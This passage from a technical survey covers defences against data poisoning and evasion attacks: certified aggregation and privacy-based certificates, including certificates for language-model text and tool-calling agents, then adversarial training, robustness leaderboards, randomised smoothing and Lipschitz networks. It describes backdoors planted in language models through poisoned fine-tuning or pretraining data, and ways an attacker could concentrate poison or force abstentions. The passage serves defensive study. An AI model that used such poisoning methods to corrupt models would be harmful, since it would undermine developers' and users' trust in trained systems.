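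*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses more careful accounting to get larger certificates for the same noise, and also covers changes to the input at prediction time. It points out that an earlier analysis needed correcting because it hadn't allowed for how several poisoned records can act together in the same training step. The method still requires training many models, and the noise still reduces accuracy.

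Ma and colleagues also attacked privately trained models, and did less damage than the limit they had proved. They think privacy may protect models better than the proof guarantees, but a better attack might have come closer to the limit.

### Certificates for generated text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. If poison changes the third token, a certificate for the fourth no longer applies, because the model is now continuing a different text. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, avoid this problem by having the ensemble vote on each token before any model moves on to the next. The certificate for a passage is then the smallest certificate among its tokens.

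They certify two properties. An answer is stable if no attacker within the budget can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no such attacker can make the model produce a particular harmful text. Stability is often stricter than necessary, since it counts a harmless change of wording as a failure. Validity is also easier to prove. Suppose 20 models vote on a token, giving nine votes to one candidate, seven to a second, four to a third and none to a harmful fourth. An attacker can put the second candidate first by changing two votes, but needs to change six to put the harmful one first, because that requires taking votes from both leaders.

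Their largest experiment, published in February 2026, tested an AI agent that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each. In the median test case, the certificate guaranteed that up to 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, could not switch the agent's choice to another valid tool call. This was just under the ceiling of 250. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

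Safety training was harder to certify. They used 20 parts here, so no single certificate can exceed ten. The table shows results for the smallest of their three models. The first two rows use an improved, two-stage vote.

| Poisoning budget | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers whose first token is certified stable | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| Average length of the stable opening, in tokens | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
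| Average length before a given harmful text becomes possible, in tokens | 20.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 9.2 |

Even with one poisoned example, the guarantee of stability ends after about eight tokens, roughly half a sentence. Ghitu and Wicker get longer guarantees by assuming that the attacker must succeed on many prompts with the same poison. This assumption is reasonable for some attackers, but an attacker who targets a single prompt can use all the poisoned data on it.

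These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the copies that vote start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model would be in every copy. Ghitu and Wicker also leave triggers in the user's prompt as an open problem.

### Are the budgets large enough?

Some certificates are large enough to cover the smallest known attacks. Levine and Feizi's certificate for MNIST covers 509 insertions, or 0.85% of the dataset, and the tool-calling certificate would cover a few hundred planted examples. But their CIFAR-10 certificate covers nine insertions, or 0.018% of the dataset, and the gap between certificates and known attacks is wider on large datasets. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) applied DPA to 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. With the data split into 16 parts, the certificate can cover at most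 eight poisoned images, while 32 were enough to give a backdoor a 70% success rate on an ordinary model. DPA also reduced accuracy from 52.5% to 18.3%.

With the same 32 poisoned images, four times as many as the largest possible certificate covers, the attack succeeded only 23% of the time against the 16 voting models. Each model saw about two of the images, too few to learn the trigger reliably. With 128 poisoned images, the success rate rose to 84%. Voting also helped when Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the safety data. The most successful attack worked 49% of the time on a single model and 6% of the time on the 20-model ensemble. Neither test used an attack designed to beat a vote. An attacker who knows the hash might be able to choose which parts the poison lands in and concentrate it on the models that are easiest to corrupt. The measured success rates don't reflect such an attack,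 although the certificates already account for it.

For pretraining, certificates of a useful size are not feasible. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor. A DPA certificate covering 250 poisoned documents requires at least 500 separately pretrained models that all agree, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text. Ten models might be enough to stop that attack in practice, since each would see about 25 of the documents and even 100 were too few in their experiments. But the attacker could then plant 2,500 documents, so that each model would again see about 250.

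Certificates of this kind don't help when poison makes up 40% or more of the dataset, as it did in *Phantom Transfer*, because every part would contain some. A single dishonest supplier can also contribute more poisoned records than a certificate covers. In the warfarin data, the average contributor supplied 2% of the records, more than twice the share that DPA certified on MNIST. If the defender can establish who supplied each record, it may be better to split the data by supplier. With 50 suppliers, one model trained on each supplier's data, and a vote of 40 to 10, up to 14 suppliers could falsify everything they sent without changing the answer, though a fifteenth could force a tie.

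## Does training on attacked inputs protect predictions?

The defences described so far deal with false training data, so they do little for a utility whose archive is clean but whose live readings an attacker can alter. The best-tested empirical defence against such evasion is **adversarial training**, in which the defender attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences, and the only two that performed as claimed both used adversarial training.

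### One step of training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the data as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's, so the formula is called a min-max problem. Training alternates between solving the two. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used the settings below for CIFAR-10, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

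1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and run ten steps of PGD on each image, with a step size of 2/255 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the changed images, using the original labels, and shift the parameters to lower it.
4. Throw the changed images away. The parameters are now different, so the next pass needs new attacks.

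For a linear model, step 2 has an exact answer. Suppose the model multiplies an input's two features by the weights (2, −1), adds the results and picks the first class if the score is positive. The input (0.5, 0.8) belongs to the first class and scores 0.2, so the model classifies it correctly. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 does the most damage by moving each feature the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight. This changes the input to (0.4, 0.9) and lowers the score by $0.1 \times (2+1) = 0.3$, to −0.1, so the model picks the wrong class. For a budget of $\varepsilon$, the largest possible fall in the score is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

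The defender now trains on (0.4, 0.9). Shifting the weights in the direction of an input raises its score fastest, so the defender adds half of this input to the weights, which gives (2.2, −0.55). The clean input now scores 0.66. The attacker can lower that by at most 0.275, to 0.385, so no change within the budget can alter the prediction.

The same sum explains why faint changes do so much harm to image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 brightness values. If a linear model gave each one a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing them all by 8/255 could move the score by 0.96, even though each change would contribute only about 0.0003.

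Neural networks have no formula for the worst change an attacker can make to an input. Ten steps of PGD find a bad change, but perhaps not the worst one, so the defender may be minimising an underestimate of the worst loss. Adversarial training is therefore an empirical defence and gives no certificate.

### Choosing how much robustness to buy

A 2019 variant called TRADES splits the loss into two parts:

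$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's class probabilities from the ones it gives the clean image. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight of the second part, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

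Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on a clean image but 60% under attack. A second network gives it 70% in both cases. The first network's loss is $0.105 + 0.226\beta$ and the second's is 0.357. With $\beta = 1$, the first network has the lower loss. With $\beta = 5$, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the first network's loss rises to 1.24, so training favours the second network, which is less confident on the clean image but gives the same prediction under attack.

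TRADES needs the same careful testing as any other defence. Talluri cites a 2025 paper in which TRADES masked gradients under certain combinations of $\beta$, batch size and learning rate, so tests with standard attacks overstated its robustness.

### How robust are the best models?

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack and ranks them by accuracy under the most damaging attack known for each. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models in July 2026. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the model that did best against AutoAttack classified 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of unaltered images correctly.

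That score is too high. The model is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added component, MeanSparse, which flattens small variations in the network's internal features. MeanSparse is similar to the utility engineers' rounding, and the same kind of adaptive attack works against it. RobustBench lists the results of such attacks next to the AutoAttack scores.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
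|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, the same model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, a model from 2023 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, the same model with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

On both datasets, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score but slightly lowered accuracy under the best known attack. RobustBench therefore ranks the model without MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10. That model was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), though the leaderboard's newest models date from 2024. Accuracy under attack has improved since 2018, when the adversarial training that Athalye and colleagues tested kept 47% at almost the same budget. But the best model still misclassifies more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack.

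ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual budget is half as large, 4/255. The top model in Bunzel's survey has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. It also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may be overstated. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger model that the survey does not include. That model has a billion parameters and reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later reported 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

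### Does more data help?

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from training on images that other AI models had generated. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million of them, whereas the original training set has 50,000. To find out what further growth would achieve, they trained eight sizes of network on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the resulting losses to a formula:

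$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. Worse synthetic images raise both $B$ and $E$, so adding more of them can't fully make up for their poor quality. The fit also showed that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their datasets. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about a point higher.

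The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic data. The researchers suspected that some attacked images no longer show what their labels say, so three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had got wrong. They judged 727 of these invalid, and 39% of the invalid images had become convincing pictures of something else. If people would get all the other attacked images right, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The panel was very small and its human judges had developed the network, but the result suggests that a perfect score is impossible at this attack budget. Reaching human accuracy by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations,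 compared with somewhat over $10^{21}$ for their best network.

The synthetic images may also inflate the scores. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RobustBench* that large synthetic datasets contain many images very similar to the test images, and that training on the most similar 1% could give about as much robustness as training on the whole set. Some of the recorded progress may therefore not carry over to new photographs.

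To separate the effect of more varied data from that of longer training, Wang and colleagues replaced the standard 1.3 million ImageNet images with a set of 13 million but kept the total number of examples processed during training the same. Robust accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. Moving up to their next size of network added 2.2 points on the large set but only 0.2 on the small one.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether training data makes models robust without adversarial training. They tested 36 existing image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against six groups of changes: random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture, inserted objects, corruptions such as noise and blur, and artistic renderings. For each model they measured the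 attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassified after the change.

When Zimmerli and colleagues considered each factor separately, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point drop. But big models usually train on big datasets. When both factors were fitted together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points, while that of model size fell only to 12.5. The choice of data mattered more than the amount. The most robust model, with an attack success rate of 10.3%, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many did not quite match it. Many models trained on loosely filtered web images were less robust than the size of their datasets would predict.

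None of these attacks used gradients, and few of the models had any adversarial training. The results therefore apply to visible changes that nobody has optimised against a particular model, and they don't show how the same models would perform against PGD.

### Learning the attack instead of the task

Adversarially trained networks can overfit in two ways, one of which depends on the length of training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for a network trained with ten-step PGD, robust accuracy on test images typically jumps when the researchers first reduce the size of the parameter updates, then falls substantially as training continues. The network is still getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, but this no longer helps with new ones. A defender who doesn't track robust accuracy on separate images may keep training well past the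 best point.

A network can also overfit to the attack used in training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet classifiers on attacks that take a single large step, and these classifiers became robust to single-step attacks. Some were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The direction in which the attack changed each pixel depended on the true label, so the changes contained information about the label, which the network learned to use. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. High accuracy under the training attack therefore did not show that the network could resist other attacks.

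Multi-step attacks with random starts leave less regular patterns, which is one reason they became standard. Training on stronger attacks seems to help. Wang and colleagues trained a network mostly on single-step attacks, which take little compute, and finished with a short stage at full image size. Against a 20-step test attack, its accuracy was 50.6% when the last stage used one attack step and 52.5% when it used three.

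### Changes the training did not include

A network that resists every $\ell_\infty$ attack within its budget may still fail against a different kind of change. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an $\ell_1$ budget lets an attacker concentrate a large change on a few inputs. In the linear example, the attacker moved two inputs by 0.1 each, or 0.2 in total. With an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.2, the attacker could move only the input with the larger weight by 0.2 and lower the score by 0.4 instead of 0.3. The training step raised that weight from 2 to 2.2, so the same $\ell_1$ attack now lowers the score by 0.44, even though the $\ell_\infty$ attack has become weaker.

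Real networks show a similar gap. Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and their accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst of three norms than under $\ell_\infty$ alone. The $\ell_1$ attacks reduced accuracy the most.

Robustness carried over better to other types of attack in Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter network. It had trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, yet kept 70.4% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks and 46.7% under $\ell_1$, about 13 to 14 points higher than earlier models. Scale may not explain all of the gain, because the network also finished its training on larger images. In the same comparison, a model from Singh, Croce and Hein's *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* improved from 47.0% to 56.2% under $\ell_2$ and from 22.2% to 33.8% under $\ell_1$ just from being tested on larger images.

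Training on attacked inputs may also fail to protect against larger budgets. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. In the linear example, the model retrained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 withstands any budget below 0.24 and fails above it. Nobody can read such a threshold off a neural network's weights, so the defender has to test each budget separately. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths against 16 models. When the attacker could choose the worst combination for each model, accuracy was below that of random guessing.

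No norm usefully measures the size of some changes to a picture. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on pictures partly covered by coloured geometric masks. The training protected the networks against masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not against masks in new colours. By contrast, six volunteers classified over 93% of the pictures correctly at every opacity of the study's most damaging mask.

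### Training on several attacks at once

An obvious remedy is to include more kinds of attack in training. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares the main ways of doing this. The method that needs the least computation picks one type of attack at random for each step. A refinement more often picks the types that the network currently handles worst. Other methods run every attack at every step and combine the resulting gradients, which takes a lot of computation when there are many attacks.

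The appropriate measure for such models is union accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack. As *S2O* (2026) points out, union accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging norm. It is often lower, because different attacks may succeed on different images. *S2O* tests CIFAR-10 models with an $\ell_1$ budget of 12, enough to turn four pixels from black to white, alongside the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5.

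*Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them according to the input. On CIFAR-100 it reached a union accuracy of 18.23% over the three norms, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. On a 100-class version of ImageNet it reached 39.65%, compared with 37.52% and 35.84%, and it classified 73.58% of unattacked images correctly. Training on several norms therefore helps, but by a few points at a time, and the model still misclassifies more than four in five CIFAR-100 images under at least one of the three attacks.

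## Can a prediction be proved safe from small input changes?

Adversarial training gives no certificate. A certificate has to cover every change within the budget, and checking them one by one is impossible on a large neural network. The most widely used alternative is **randomised smoothing**, which replaces the network's answer for an input with its most common answer across noisy copies of that input.

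### Voting over noisy copies

The procedure works with any classifier.

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the classifier on each copy.
3. Return the most frequent answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing the result of the vote. If the classifier gives the winning answer to noisy copies with a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, the vote stays the same for every change with an $\ell_2$ norm below

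$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the inverse normal, is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. For $p = 0.99$ it is about 2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is about 1.16.

To see why this holds, think of the noisy copies as a cloud around the input. An attacker who changes the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$ but doesn't change its shape. The defender knows that the winning answer has a share $p$ of the original cloud, but not where the other answers lie. In the worst case they all lie where the move increases the density by the largest factor, which is at the far end of the cloud in the direction of $\delta$. The boundary between the winning answer and the others is then a flat surface at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original input. After the move, the winner's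 share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of size 1 reduces the share from 99% to about 63%, and a change of 1.16 reduces it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. A classifier with this flat boundary would change its answer just beyond the radius, so nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone.

The formula treats all the losing answers as one answer, which can make the radius smaller than necessary. If the winner has 60% of the votes and no other answer has more than 10%, the formula gives a radius of 0.13 with $\sigma = 0.5$. Cohen and colleagues' general version replaces $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with half the difference between the values of $\Phi^{-1}$ for the two largest shares, and gives 0.38.

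### What sampling takes away

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by counting votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the leading answer, then 100,000 fresh ones to estimate its share. They put a lower confidence limit into the formula instead of the observed share. This limit exceeds the true share at most one time in a thousand. The table shows how using it changes the radius when $\sigma = 0.5$.

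| Noisy copies | Radius if 99% of them agree | Radius if all of them agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.14 | 1.91 |

With 99% agreement, the radius approaches its true value of 1.16 fairly quickly as the number of copies grows. Large radii need many more copies, because even a unanimous vote of $n$ copies proves only that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. With 100,000 copies, the provable radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$, however robust the classifier is.

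Raising $\sigma$ increases the radius for a given $p$, but the added noise also obscures the picture, which lowers $p$. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical $\ell_2$ norm of about 28, roughly 24 times the radius of 1.16 that it certifies. Ordinary networks often misclassify images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The next table gives their results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the vote classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the one in the first column.

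| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best $\sigma$ for this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor, and only 500 images were certified. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at that speed, the full set of 50,000 test images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

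A defender who wants only the answer, without a radius, needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The system gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and for 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by changing the input to bring the vote near a tie. The system then gives no answer rather than a wrong one, which may be almost as harmful to a utility that needs the answer within the hour.

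### Shortcuts, and what they do to the guarantee

The safest way to save time is to use fewer copies and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies causes little loss. The guarantee is just as reliable because the confidence limit already allows for the smaller sample.

Two methods from 2026 avoid running the network on noisy copies at prediction time, and both weaken the guarantee. In RRISE, Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict from the clean image what share of the vote the winner would get. They compare its predictions with real votes on a set of calibration images and find a correction large enough to cover most of its overestimates. The system subtracts this correction from every later prediction before it computes the radius. On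 CIFAR-10, one pass through the surrogate gave a correct answer with a positive radius for 70.3% of images, compared with 70.9% using 10,000 noisy copies. Training the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 predictions.

The main results allow a failure rate of 25%, where Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. The 70.9% for sampling also uses the 25% rate. The failure rate is also an average over inputs that resemble the calibration images, but an attacker could search for inputs on which the surrogate is badly wrong. The certificate describes what the real vote would do, but the system returns the answer of the surrogate, an ordinary neural network that an attacker may be able to fool.

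In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy copies with a calculation. They measure how the network's internal features respond to very small changes in the input, assume that the response grows in proportion for larger changes, and derive an approximate distribution of the class scores under noise. They then draw 100,000 samples from that distribution, which takes little computation. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8, and on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

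The confidence limit here covers the error from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the error in the approximation itself, which seems to be large. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a network that had not trained on noisy images, real sampling gave a correct, certified answer for 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images. The approximation gave 85.4%. If the network gets most noisy copies wrong, the 85.4% figure can't describe the vote that the theorem is about. Noise this strong is far outside the range in which a network's output changes in proportion to the noise, so the approximation's results are not certificates in Cohen and colleagues' sense.

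Discarding some of the noisy copies can also invalidate the proof. Suppose a system makes 1,000 copies and discards 900 on which the network is unsure. Of the remaining 100, 90 vote for one answer and ten for another. Putting 90% into the usual formula gives a radius of $1.28\sigma$. But the proof relies on each answer's share of all the copies, and the winner has only 9% of those. The number of discarded copies can also change when the attacker changes the input.

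In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) constructed a case in which the formula gives a radius of 0.19 but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found answers that changed inside the computed radii of AuditVotes, a released defence. The remedy is to count the discarded copies in the total. In the example, the two shares become 9% and 1%, and the general formula gives a valid radius of about $0.49\sigma$, before any allowance for sampling error.

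### Passing a box through the network

**Interval bounds** give a certificate that doesn't involve chance. The defender starts with a range for every input value and works out the range of possible outputs layer by layer.

Suppose a network has one input, $x = 2$, and an attacker may change it by up to 0.1. Two units in the first layer compute $3x$ and $2x$, and the score is the first minus the second. A positive score means class A. The input lies between 1.9 and 2.1, so the first unit lies between 5.7 and 6.3 and the second between 3.8 and 4.2. The score is therefore at least $5.7 - 4.2 = 1.5$ and at most $6.3 - 3.8 = 2.5$. Every score in this range is positive, which proves that the attacker can't change the prediction.

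The true range is much narrower, because the score is $3x - 2x = x$ and can only lie between 1.9 and 2.1. Interval bounds pair the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other, although no single input produces both. With a budget of 0.5, the computed range is −0.5 to 4.5 and the proof fails, even though the true score never falls below 1.5. The limits in Abstract Gradient Training move further apart for the same reason. Each further layer can add more impossible combinations, so the bounds tend to become useless in deep networks that were not trained with them in mind.

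Exact methods avoid this slack by either finding an input change that alters the answer or proving that none exists. When Cohen and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2019, none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, and layer-by-layer bounds had not worked on ImageNet.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function has a **Lipschitz constant** of $K$ if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than $K$ times that distance. If a classifier has two classes and picks one according to the sign of a score $f(x)$, a certificate follows at once. For a positive score,

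$$f(x+\delta) \;\ge\; f(x) - K\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

so the score stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < f(x)/K$. With more classes, the defender applies the same argument to the gap between the winner's score and each rival's. If the list of all the scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the gap between any two of them has a constant of at most $\sqrt{2}$, because the attacker can lower one and raise the other at the same time. For scores of 3.0 for "dog", 2.2 for "cat" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.8 and the certified radius is $0.8/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.57$. The defender needs only one pass through the network and no noise.

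It is hard to find a small enough $K$. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid one, but it can be far too large. If one layer doubles the first input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together change nothing, so their true constant is 1. With ten of these layers, alternating, the product is 1,024, and the certified radius would be about a thousandth of the one the true constant gives.

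Designers can avoid this by building the network from operations that preserve length, such as rotations and reflections. Each operation has a constant of exactly 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. Orthogonal matrices describe these operations, and keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most of these networks were small.

In *LipNeXt* (January 2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson found a way to keep the matrix orthogonal with less computation. At each training step, their method multiplies the matrix by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal apart from small errors that the method corrects after every pass through the data. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some of its features by one position, which also preserves length. This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, while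 most earlier ones had 32 million or fewer.

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100, with synthetic images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% | – |
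| ImageNet, trained for radius 0.14 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for radius 1.0 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |

On ImageNet, LipNeXt is a clear advance at a radius of 1.0, where the earlier Lipschitz network it was compared with reached 14.2% certified accuracy. At a radius of 0.14, the gain is small if we include an earlier network that trained on synthetic images and reached 40.7%. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

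LipNeXt is still well behind randomised smoothing at the larger radius. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 network certified 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, with 57% clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, because up to 0.1% of its certificates may be wrong. This seems a minor drawback for many users. A utility that certified one answer an hour would, on average, get at most one overstated radius every six weeks, and the error would matter only if an attack fell between the true radius and the certified one. Speed is probably the better reason to choose a Lipschitz network, which certifies an image in one pass, while smoothing needs 100,000.

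### Are the radii large enough to matter?

Critics object that certified radii are tiny, which is largely true for images, and that real attackers don't confine themselves to $\ell_2$ balls. An $\ell_2$ change of 1.0 can turn one colour value of one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 colour values by 8 levels out of 255. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget in tests of adversarial training lets the attacker change every value by up to 4/255, which gives an $\ell_2$ norm of up to about 6.1. That is twice the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' table, at which they certified only 12% of images. The best adversarially trained models keep about 71% accuracy against known attacks under that budget, but nobody has proved that this accuracy would hold against every attack the budget allows.

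The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the usual budget of 8/255 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.7. Both comparisons somewhat understate the robustness of certified predictions, which may well hold beyond the proven radius. Cohen and colleagues also point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so smoothing can use a larger $\sigma$ on them and certify larger radii.

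With fewer inputs, the same mathematics gives more useful guarantees. Suppose the utility classifies tomorrow's demand as low, normal or high from 24 hourly readings, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 megawatts. If 99% of the noisy copies give the same answer, the certified radius is about 116 megawatts. That covers an attacker who changes one reading by up to 116 megawatts, or all 24 by up to about 23. Whether the classifier can still tell normal days from high ones through that much noise depends on how far apart they are. (Smoothing a numerical forecast needs a different argument, because there is no vote to count.)

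The second complaint, about the shape of the budget, is harder to answer. A hijacked meter may report a value that is wrong by 400 megawatts, far outside a radius of 116. The defender can choose noise that better suits the expected tampering. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that, in general, the noise need not follow a bell curve and the data need not be continuous, as long as the defender can bound how much the distribution of noisy copies shifts when the input changes. For example, randomly flipping training labels gives certificates against poisoned labels.

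For live inputs, smoothing with uniform noise gives certificates in the $\ell_1$ norm, which suit an attacker who makes large changes to a few values. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, ordinary sampling with uniform noise certified 59.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_1$ radius of 1.0, using a network trained on noisy images. Researchers have also extended smoothing to rotations and other geometric changes. Progress has been poorest for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical limits keep the certified radii for these budgets small on images.

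Smoothing can also work for models that write text. Seferis and colleagues add noise to the image given to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and have a second model sort the answers into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless". The vote is then over these classes, so the usual theorem applies. They prove the theorem still applies if the second model makes mistakes, as long as it is wrong less than half the time and errs equally often in both directions.

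The system can certify the wrong class if the second model mislabels answers. Suppose 40% of the answers are harmless, and the second model recognises all of those but also labels a fifth of the harmful ones harmless. It will label 52% of the answers harmless, and the system will certify the wrong class. The certificate also covers only changes to the picture, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who can edit the written question.

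## Can manipulated inputs be detected or cleaned before the model uses them?

Adversarial training and most certificates require a specially trained model. A utility that bought its model from someone else may prefer to leave the model unchanged and screen or clean the inputs before they reach it. It can reject inputs that look suspicious, or try to clean every input.

### Comparing an input with a simplified copy

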